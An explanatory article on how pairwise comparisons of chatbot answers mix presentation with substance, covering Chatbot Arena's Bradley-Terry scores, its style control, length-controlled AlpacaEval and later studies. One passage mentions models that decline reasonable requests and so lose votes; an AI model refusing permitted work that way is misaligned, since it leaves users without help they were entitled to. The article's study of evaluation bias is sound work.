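# Separating presentation from substance in pairwise comparisons of AI answers

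## How pairwise comparisons work and where presentation enters

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same question, usually from two different AI models, and picks the better one. Developers and researchers collect very large numbers of these verdicts to rank chatbots and to train them. The method suits open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a tax rule. Its weakness is that a single verdict covers both an answer's substance (what it asserts or does, and whether that is correct, complete and relevant to the request) and its presentation (length, formatting, tone and wording). It is impossible to tell from the verdict alone which of the two decided it.

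### One battle

Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge, and two answers come back. Here is the first:

> No, bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter, because its starch recrystallises more quickly in the cold. It's best to keep the loaf in a bag at room temperature for two or three days and freeze whatever you won't eat by then.

And the second:

> #### Should you refrigerate bread?
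> **No.** Bread goes stale **faster** in the fridge than on the counter.
>
> #### Why it happens
> Bread goes stale as its **starch recrystallises**, which happens **faster in the cold**.
>
> #### What to do instead
> - Bread you'll eat in the **next two or three days** can stay in a bag at room temperature.
> - You can **freeze** the rest.

Both answers give the same facts, but the second uses nearly twice as many words and adds headings, bold type and a list, which chat programs display from simple text marks known as Markdown. Whichever answer a reader prefers, presentation explains the choice. In a real pair, the longer answer would probably also mention that the fridge slows mould, which is true and useful. Nobody could then tell whether a reader voted for the extra fact or the presentation.

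The best-known site for such contests is Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS opened to the public in April 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single contest, or battle, works. The site picks two models, hides their names, sends both the visitor's prompt and shows their answers side by side. The visitor votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can choose a winner. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast after that do not count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

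Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they reasoned that they could not hold a crowd of strangers to one grading rubric, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Conversations in their early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange. They found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that the crowd did not vote carelessly, but it is weaker evidence that presentation did not sway the votes, since experts see the same headings and might like them just as much.

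### Who gives the verdicts, and what for

Website visitors supply by far the most verdicts. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models on 22 November. Other organisations pay or recruit their judges. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes human evaluators who compare two models' responses to the same prompt. *MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' preferences and tested whether length, headers, lists, bold text and citations affected their choices.

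Human judges are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use an AI judge, a language model that is given the prompt and both answers and told to pick the better one. Two widely used tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, began with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Such tests typically compare each new model with the same opponent and report the new model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

A reward model does a related job during training, reading a prompt and one answer and returning a number. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with pairs of answers that people have labelled with a preference. They assume that each person privately assigns some reward to each answer, and fit a scoring function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. That function then scores the chatbot's new answers during reinforcement learning,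 the stage of training that shifts the chatbot toward answers that score highly.

In a ranking, raters' preference for headings puts some models a few places too high. In training, the same preference can change how the chatbot writes, because a reward model that has learned it will reward the chatbot for using more headings. The two uses also influence each other. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its voters' feedback with model developers and tests models before their release. LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

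### From votes to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. With 427 models there are more than 90,000 possible pairs, and some of them will meet rarely or never. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

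P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and A's chance of winning is one half. If A is stronger by 0.3, exp(−0.3) is about 0.741 and A's chance is 1/1.741, or about 57%. The odds on A are then exp(0.3), or about 1.35 to 1.

Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so the analyst estimates them from the votes using logistic regression, which finds the strengths that make those votes most probable. Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every prediction the same, so the analyst has to choose a reference point.

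Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense in chess, where players can improve. LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most language models stay fixed once released, so the order of the battles should not matter. The new ratings were also much more stable.

The chess scale stayed in use after the change. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, the win formula uses powers of 10, and by the usual chess convention a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The Bradley-Terry formula above uses powers of e, so converting its strengths to chess points requires dividing by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's arena, Compar:IA, gives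 the conversion as 1000 + 400 × strength / ln 10. One unit of strength therefore equals about 174 points, and the gap of 0.3 comes to about 52.

| Gap in strength | Gap in points | Odds on the stronger model | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 26 | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 52 | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.303 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

On 22 November 2026 the leader of Arena's text ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, stood at 1,527 and the tenth-place model at 1,501. Fifty-two points is twice that gap, so it is a large difference even on a scale that runs past 1,500. With a 26-point gap, shown in the table's first row, the leader should win about 54 of every 100 battles against the tenth-place model. Anything that shifts a few votes in a hundred can therefore reorder the top ten, and voters' fondness for tidy formatting could plausibly do that.

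The formula also assumes that score differences add up. If A leads B by 0.3 and B leads C by 0.3, then A must lead C by 0.6 and beat it 65% of the time. Actual votes may not follow this pattern. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single score per model can represent. They also note that the standard ways of training on human preferences use the same equation, so those methods share this limitation.

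### Why votes alone cannot divide up a win

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single score that reflects every reason people had for choosing it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes two hypothetical models. One writes good code and gets its facts right, but its answers are terse. The other is less often correct but writes long, flowery answers with excellent formatting. The two could easily get the same score, and the scores wouldn't show that people chose them for different reasons.

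Longer and more heavily formatted answers generally win more often, but this reveals little about why they win. Across 116 models on Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average use of bold, lists and headers and its rating. Formatting may sway voters whatever the content, or stronger models may organise their answers better as part of answering better. Either could produce this correlation, and the researchers conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate the two explanations.

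*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case of length coinciding with quality. Its researchers generated outputs at several intended levels of quality and had people compare them. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer output was also the better one by design. The human judges picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer output would have been far more accurate. With data like this, it is almost impossible to tell whether a judge prefers longer outputs or recognizes better ones. The researchers then reversed the lengths and collected 300 new judgments from 12 annotators on pairs they had seen before. They caution that even this did not isolate length, because regenerating a text to hit a word count may also change its quality.

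Collecting more data does not remove the effect of presentation. Frauen and colleagues consider an AI judge that favors long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. Each further judgment makes the estimate more precise, but it still estimates the wrong quantity. The same is true of nine million human votes if the goal is to measure substance alone.

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. For example, the breadth of a model's knowledge confounds the relationship between answer length and winning. A model that knows more writes longer answers and is also right more often, so longer answers would win more even if no voter cared about length. Battles remove one common confounder, the difficulty of the question, because both models answer the same prompt. In ordinary use, if a company routes its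 harder queries to its larger model, that model's record will look worse than it should.

A mediator is something through which a cause affects an outcome. Suppose a developer retrains a model to give fuller explanations. Its answers get longer, and it wins more because voters like the longer answers. Length is then a mediator between the model and its wins. Holding length equal removes the effect of length and gives an estimate of how the model would do in battles between equally long answers, most of which never took place.

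Researchers do not always distinguish confounders from mediators. LMSYS and *MedArena* call length and formatting confounders, though LMSYS concedes that the definition is somewhat open to interpretation. If the question is which model people prefer, "mediator" seems the better word, because the length of an answer does not affect which model the site picked to write it.

### Features that belong to both, and four ways to proceed

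Some features of an answer belong to both presentation and substance. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem longer and may also make it better, which LMSYS gives as an example of something its own analysis could not account for. Clear structure can also be part of the substance. In instructions for changing a tyre, the numbering tells the reader to loosen the nuts before raising the car. The French votes hint at the same overlap. On coding requests, answers with more code blocks had 13% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference, while on writing tasks the odds were 6% lower. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with rough keyword rules and treat these figures as exploratory, but the pattern is what one would expect if voters reward formatting where it is useful.

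Separating presentation from substance requires deciding what counts as presentation. Researchers have tried four main approaches. They can adjust the votes statistically by adding measured differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression, as Arena's style control does. They can rewrite the answers to change the presentation while trying to keep the content, and see whether the judge's choice changes. They can pair a polished answer that contains errors with a plain, correct one and see which the judge prefers. Or they can measure accuracy separately, without adjusting for style, by checking the claims in each answer.

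## Chatbot Arena's style control: estimating the effect of length and formatting from votes

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, was tied for sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chatbot Arena's overall ranking. Anecdotally, people who used Claude thought it deserved to rank higher. LMSYS suspected that presentation was part of the reason and introduced style control to correct for it. The correction needed no new votes, because LMSYS already had the text of both answers in every battle.

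### Turning two answers into four numbers

Style control starts by counting four things in each answer: tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), headers, bold phrases and list items. For each of the four, LMSYS then calculates

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A is the count for the left-hand answer and B the count for the right-hand one. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the left-hand answer has more.

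Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the combined length of the answers. LMSYS gives the example of two pairs that both differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, and the formula gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The result depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so an answer twice as long as the other always gets about 0.33, and one three times as long always gets 0.5.

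The alternative is the plain difference, A − B, which Zilinskas and colleagues used with the votes from Compar:IA. In their fuller models, they had to cap the most extreme 1% of differences at each end so that a few unusual battles would not dominate the estimates.

The formula suits length better than formatting, because every answer has some length but many have no headers. Of the two answers about bread in the previous section, one has three headers and the other has none, which gives (3 − 0)/(3 + 0) = 1. One header or thirty against none would also give 1. Similarly, if one answer has no bold type, a single bold word in the other counts as much as bold type on every line.

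If neither answer has any headers, the formula divides zero by zero. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to their own small arena and set the feature to 0 in such cases. They also removed code blocks before counting, presumably because Python comments start with the same # sign as Markdown headers.

The last step is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average over all battles and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average for every feature, so the analyst can compare the effects of length and bold type.

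### Fitting strength and style together

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two strengths, a − b. Style control adds four terms to that difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z is one of the standardised differences between the two answers, and each g is a style coefficient, which measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Each model has its own strength, but the four style coefficients are the same for all battles. A single logistic regression estimates both the strengths and the coefficients. LMSYS describes the length difference as having its own Arena score, as a model does.

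A single regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. Two models may meet hundreds of times, and in some of those battles the first will write more than it usually does against the second. If it also wins more often in those battles, the estimated length coefficient goes up. A model that usually writes long answers then gets a lower strength estimate than its win record alone would give it.

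Suppose model A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their battles. The odds on A are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap in strength of 0.405, or about 70 points. If the length coefficient is 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 of that gap. The remaining 0.156 is about 27 points, and the statistical model predicts that A would win 54% of battles between equally long answers. Because A's answers are always longer by the same amount, the length coefficient could not be estimated from the battles between A and B alone. It would have to be estimated from other pairs of models, on the assumption that voters treat length the same way for every pair.

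### The size of the coefficients

LMSYS fitted the regression three times: with all four features, with the formatting features only, and with length only.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Huang and colleagues, who list the top row beside their own estimates, state that each coefficient multiplies a standardised difference, so the table gives the change in the log-odds of winning per standard deviation. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, but one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer has odds of exp(0.249), or about 1.28 to 1, and wins about 56% of the time. This advantage is worth about 43 points on the Elo scale used in chess, more than the 26 points that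 separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

An increase of one standard deviation in the number of list items corresponds to only about 5 points by the same conversion, and the effects of headers and bold are even smaller. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary.

LMSYS does not report the standard deviation of the length feature in its post, so readers cannot convert the coefficient directly into a claim such as "an answer twice as long wins 56% of the time". If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase from equal length would mean that one answer had about 1.9 times as many tokens as the other.

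Long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold type, so when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include some of length's effect. Adding length lowers the coefficient for lists by 72%, for bold by 66% and for headers by 45%. Adding formatting to a regression that already includes length lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249. In Arena's 2024 votes, length therefore predicted the winner between similarly formatted answers much better than formatting did between answers of similar length.

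The formatting coefficients may understate how much readers care about formatting, because the length coefficient may include some of its effect. Length and formatting usually rise and fall together, so few battles differ in only one of them, and the separate estimates depend heavily on those few. The formatting measures are also cruder than the length measure, because when one answer has no bold text, they have the same value whether the other has one bold word or thirty.

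The French votes show how much the estimate for one feature depends on which others the analyst includes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a standard deviation more bold type went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the regression, 19% when the other formatting features were included, and about 11% when length and several measures of language were added too. In that last regression, length went with only 8% higher odds, so bold predicted votes slightly better than length did. These figures can't be compared in size with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised plain differences instead of proportional ones. They advise against reading any of the numbers as one feature's own contribution.

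### Which models moved

LMSYS published the ranks before and after each version of the correction, both for all prompts and for a category of harder prompts.

| Model | All prompts: original rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four features | Hard prompts: original rank | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
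| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models fell furthest. xAI's Grok-2-mini went from 6th to 18th overall, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Google's experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro models drew level with the leader. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote in its introduction that the model rose substantially.

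Ranks make the changes look bigger than they are. Arena gives models the same rank when its confidence intervals cannot separate them, and five models shared sixth place before the correction. When scores are this close, a model that loses a few dozen points can fall ten places.

Claude 3 Opus ranked 8th when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, but 10th when it corrected for both formatting and length. This is probably because Opus used little formatting, even for the length of its answers. Without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients are large, so the correction raises the score of a lightly formatted model a lot. Adding length shrinks those coefficients, so Opus's score rises less.

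The correction lowers the rating of any model that formats heavily, whether or not the formatting made its answers better, so the table doesn't identify which models had been cheating or which ones voters had judged unfairly. Across 116 models on Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating after a correction for formatting. They point out that this confirms the correction works as designed but doesn't show whether it removed bias or quality.

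### What the votes cannot settle

LMSYS acknowledged that its study was observational. It did not randomize answer length, so longer answers could have differed from shorter ones in other ways that affected the votes.

Giving each model its own strength deals with part of this problem. If better models generally write more, the regression can attribute their extra wins to strength. But it can't account for differences between one model's answers. Suppose a model gives a thorough answer to one question and a thin answer to the next. The thorough answer is longer and wins, which raises the length coefficient even if the voter cared only about the information it contained. Refusals have the same effect. A model that declines a reasonable request usually does so in a sentence or two and loses the vote, which looks like a dislike of short answers. LMSYS mentioned refusal-related words as a feature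 that an analyst could add, but its four features do not include them.

In both cases the coefficient overstates voters' preference for length itself, and the correction removes some of the credit a model earned for being complete or helpful. The coefficient could also understate that preference if a model rambled when it didn't know the answer, so that its longest answers were often its worst.

The correction also applies one length coefficient to every kind of battle, although the effect of length seems to vary a good deal. Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles by answer length and found that a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This would make sense if added text is more likely to give readers something they need when the answer is short. An average coefficient would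 correct too little for shorter answers and too much for longer ones.

A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems. An arena could take an answer, remove its headers and bold type for a random half of the visitors, and compare the votes. Both groups would see the same content, so any difference beyond chance would come from the formatting. Length would be harder to test, because it is difficult to shorten an answer without changing its content.

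LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length, Markdown and more. No such trial appears among the research articles that Arena lists for November 2025 to October 2026, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to run one. In their data, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the vote followed a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. They predicted that if bold type sways people who have little else to judge by, randomly adding it should change more votes after one exchange than after several. Their existing data can't settle this because users choose whether to continue a conversation.

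### From an option to the default ranking

Style control began as an optional ranking. According to Huang and colleagues, it has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. The scores visitors see first are therefore estimates of how models would do if their answers did not differ in length and formatting. The uncorrected ranking remains available, and Zilinskas and colleagues compared their results with both versions of Arena's ranking from July 2026.

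Style control removes only part of style's influence on a model's score. Voters still see every header and bold phrase, and the regression subtracts an estimate of the average effect of four features. Any influence of tone, wording or layout that isn't correlated with those four remains in the score. LMArena's announcement of its redesigned site therefore overstated the method by describing it as showing people's preferences with style and formatting filtered out. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

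The extra features can matter a great deal. On Compar:IA, variety of vocabulary predicted votes better than bold type did, with each standard deviation more variety associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for formatting alone, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places. When they also corrected for length and language, on a slightly smaller set of battles, it fell 48. A style-controlled ranking therefore depends on which features the analyst chooses to control for.

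Arena has not applied style control everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 after noticing that style affected search votes differently. Since July 2026 it has also offered a separate ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

Outsiders have been able to run the calculation since August 2024, when LMSYS released the code and data on votes and style. LMArena stopped maintaining the older public leaderboard code after it became a company, but in December 2025 LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced an open-source Python package containing the code now behind the leaderboards. The package fits the Bradley-Terry model, can add battle features such as differences in length and formatting, and calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of refitting the model to many resampled copies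 of the data. One of its worked examples reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. It also gives less weight to common kinds of battles, so that a newly released model with few votes counts as much as an old one.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy that governs the leaderboard, says that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the site picks each model. The reweighting corrects only for the choice of models and doesn't show whether longer answers win because they are longer or because they are better. Arena releases only part of its votes, so outside analysts can check the method and re-estimate the coefficients on a sample but cannot reproduce the whole leaderboard.

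On 12 May 2026 Arena added two terms unrelated to style to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. It had been interrupting 10% of ordinary one-model chats to show users a battle between two randomly chosen models, and it now wanted to count those votes. Arena found that the votes favored the model on the left, and also any model from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Each term accounts for one of these biases.

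Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for style. Being on the left cannot make an answer better, so subtracting that advantage removes nothing of value. The case for correcting for a shared developer is less clear. Users may prefer the manner they are used to, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same developer began.

### What newer votes show

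Liu (2026) analysed the 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025, of which about 98,000 were usable. Liu measured 11 features of the two answers in each battle, including word count, headers, bold type, bullet points, paragraph count and a score for flattery, then used logistic regression to test whether these features could predict the winner without any information about what the answers said.

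Liu tested the regression by measuring how often it scored a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing would achieve 50% and perfect prediction 100%. With all 11 features, the regression achieved 65.6%. Word count was the best predictor by far, followed by bold type and paragraph structure, while flattery made no detectable difference.

Unlike Arena's method, this regression did not include the models' strengths, so the coefficient for word count may partly reflect model strength. When Liu separately analyzed battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14. This suggests that a large part of the apparent effect of length came from stronger models writing longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues similarly found that the figure for bold in the French votes fell from 29.1% to 11.0% once they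 accounted for which model wrote each answer.

The 11 features still predicted the winner of close battles 58.5% of the time, compared with only 53% for the two models' win rates. This evidence is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Liu chose these battles because the models had similar win rates, so the win rates could hardly have predicted much, and 58.5% is not very far above guessing. Two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of very different quality to a particular question, and the better answer may also be longer or better organised.

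In 2026, Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of length and formatting using Arena's own formula. Their study mainly tested whether AI agents can train other AI models. Ten agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. People at a conference and online then compared these chatbots in blind battles, which also included a reference chatbot that NVIDIA had built from the same base model. After the first round, each agent received its chatbot's battles and had three days to improve the chatbot before a second round of voting. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

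| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 (795 votes) | Second round, 2026 (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Both length estimates are compatible with Arena's 0.249, but the intervals for both list estimates lie entirely above Arena's 0.031. Bold seemed to matter in the first round and not at all in the second, days later. With so few votes, and with features that tend to occur together, the regression probably can't separate their effects reliably. The voters and chatbots were also very different from Arena's, so these figures can't be used to measure how the tastes of Arena's voters have changed since 2024.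 They do suggest that another arena can't assume the 2024 coefficients apply to its own votes.

The same study shows how style-controlled scores can differ from people's overall preferences. In the second round, the best of the agent-trained chatbots and NVIDIA's chatbot had similar style-controlled scores, 1,061 and 1,054. But people clearly preferred NVIDIA's chatbot as it actually wrote. Its uncorrected score was 93 points higher, and it won 39 and lost 18 of the 65 extra battles Huang and colleagues arranged between the two. (Some of those battles involved web search, and the ratings exclude such battles.) The regression attributes this preference to differences in length and formatting. The uncorrected score is the better guide to which chatbot people will choose.

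The correction doesn't cancel every benefit of writing more, as another of the chatbots shows. In the first round, the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median length of just 61 tokens. Style control raised its score by 91 points, but it still came last, 207 points behind NVIDIA's. By the second round, its median answer had grown to 508 tokens, and it was only 35 points behind after the correction for length. The longer answers may have been better in ways that voters valued apart from length. Voters may also dislike extremely short answers more than a single length coefficient can capture.

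### Whether the corrected ranking is more accurate

If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should agree better than the original with independent tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on Compar:IA, where the correction can change rankings substantially. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but their expectations are not independent evidence that it is right.

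The researchers compared the rankings with seven tests of capability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. A correlation of 1 would mean that a ranking put the models in the same order as the test. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure from the research group Epoch AI. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The comparison with Epoch's index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves were justified.

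Huang and colleagues also found no improvement from the correction. Across their ten chatbots, progress on 12 capability benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with the uncorrected human ratings and 0.72 with the corrected ones.

These comparisons are too small to show that style control makes rankings worse. The French study could match only 10 to 38 models with each test. Tests of mathematics and coding also cover only some of what people ask chatbots for, so style control might improve the ranking for advice or explanation without improving its agreement with those tests. But neither study found evidence that style control brings a ranking closer to what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the rankings with and without style control side by side.

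## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: what the win rate would be at equal length

Four months before LMSYS introduced style control, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar correction to AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

### 805 instructions and one opponent

The test is a fixed list of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. The model under test and a baseline model, which in the 2024 version was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers to each instruction in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

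AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length, because people in their early data liked longer answers too. Once the test became a public leaderboard, developers could climb it by making their models write more, and Dubois and colleagues thought human judges would have been harder to exploit this way. They therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Most of those equal-length answers were never generated, so the win rate has to be estimated with a statistical model.

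### The regression

For each instruction, the regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(a + g × tanh(d / s) + k × h)

Here logistic(t) is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

- The first term, a, is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline.
- In the second, d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and g measures how much the judge's preference depends on length.
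- In the third, h is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and k allows a model to do relatively better or worse on the instructions that the baseline finds hard.

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, one two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, and further length adds almost nothing. Arena's proportional formula is also a tanh, since (A − B)/(A + B) equals the tanh of half the logarithm of A/B. But Arena's version depends on the ratio of the lengths and AlpacaEval's on the difference, so only AlpacaEval's treats 20 extra words the same in short and long answers.

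Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a = −0.2 and g = 0.5, and its answer to an instruction of average difficulty (h = 0) is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, which brings the total to 0.18 and the predicted chance of winning to 55%. If the two answers were equally long, d and the length term would both be 0, leaving a total of −0.2 and a 45% chance of winning. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these equal-length predictions over all 805 instructions.

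Dubois and colleagues include instruction difficulty because it explains some of the variation in the judge's preferences, which makes the other estimates more precise. They estimate the difficulty of every instruction once, using all the models' results, and then fit a, g and k separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

Each model also gets its own length coefficient, so length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't assume that length helps every model equally. Arena uses one coefficient for all models. But each AlpacaEval coefficient comes from 805 comparisons with a single opponent. If a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, those comparisons contain little information about its win rate at equal length.

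The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%, because every term changes sign. A win rate divided by answer length, which some users had proposed, generally has neither property.

### Asking for shorter and longer answers

To test how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models three times: with the standard prompt, with a request to be concise, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

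| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
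| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw score from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the length correction, its scores varied by less than ten points. The standard deviation across the three prompts, averaged over the models, fell from 25% of the score to 10%.

The improvement varies much more between models than that average suggests. Mixtral's corrected scores barely change, but those of the older GPT-4 still span 12 points, compared with 14 before the correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range widened slightly in percentage points, from 5.4 to 6.2, but shrank by about a third on the log-odds scale that the regression uses. Claude 2.1 still scores about the same as the older GPT-4 when asked for more detail (30.3% against 30.2%).

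It isn't clear that no change would be the ideal result, because a model told to be brief will leave out some things the reader wanted. A score that didn't depend on the answers at all would also show no change.

The correction also rearranged the leaderboard. The baseline's answers were long, averaging 2,049 characters, so most of the leading models gained from a comparison at equal length. The older GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. Snorkel's preference-tuned version of Mistral, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The gains went mainly to closed models and the biggest losses to open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that open developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

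### Whether agreement with Arena proves the correction right

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence is that the corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. Across the 38 models on both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic test they knew of. With so few models, the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Two simpler corrections raised the correlation less. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96, and averaging the longer and shorter answers separately gave 0.95.

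Arena is an imperfect check on AlpacaEval's length correction, because Arena's voters also favoured longer answers and the Arena ranking in this comparison had no correction for that. If AlpacaEval's correction removed the whole influence of length, it should have removed an influence that the Arena ranking still contained. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may respond to surface features.

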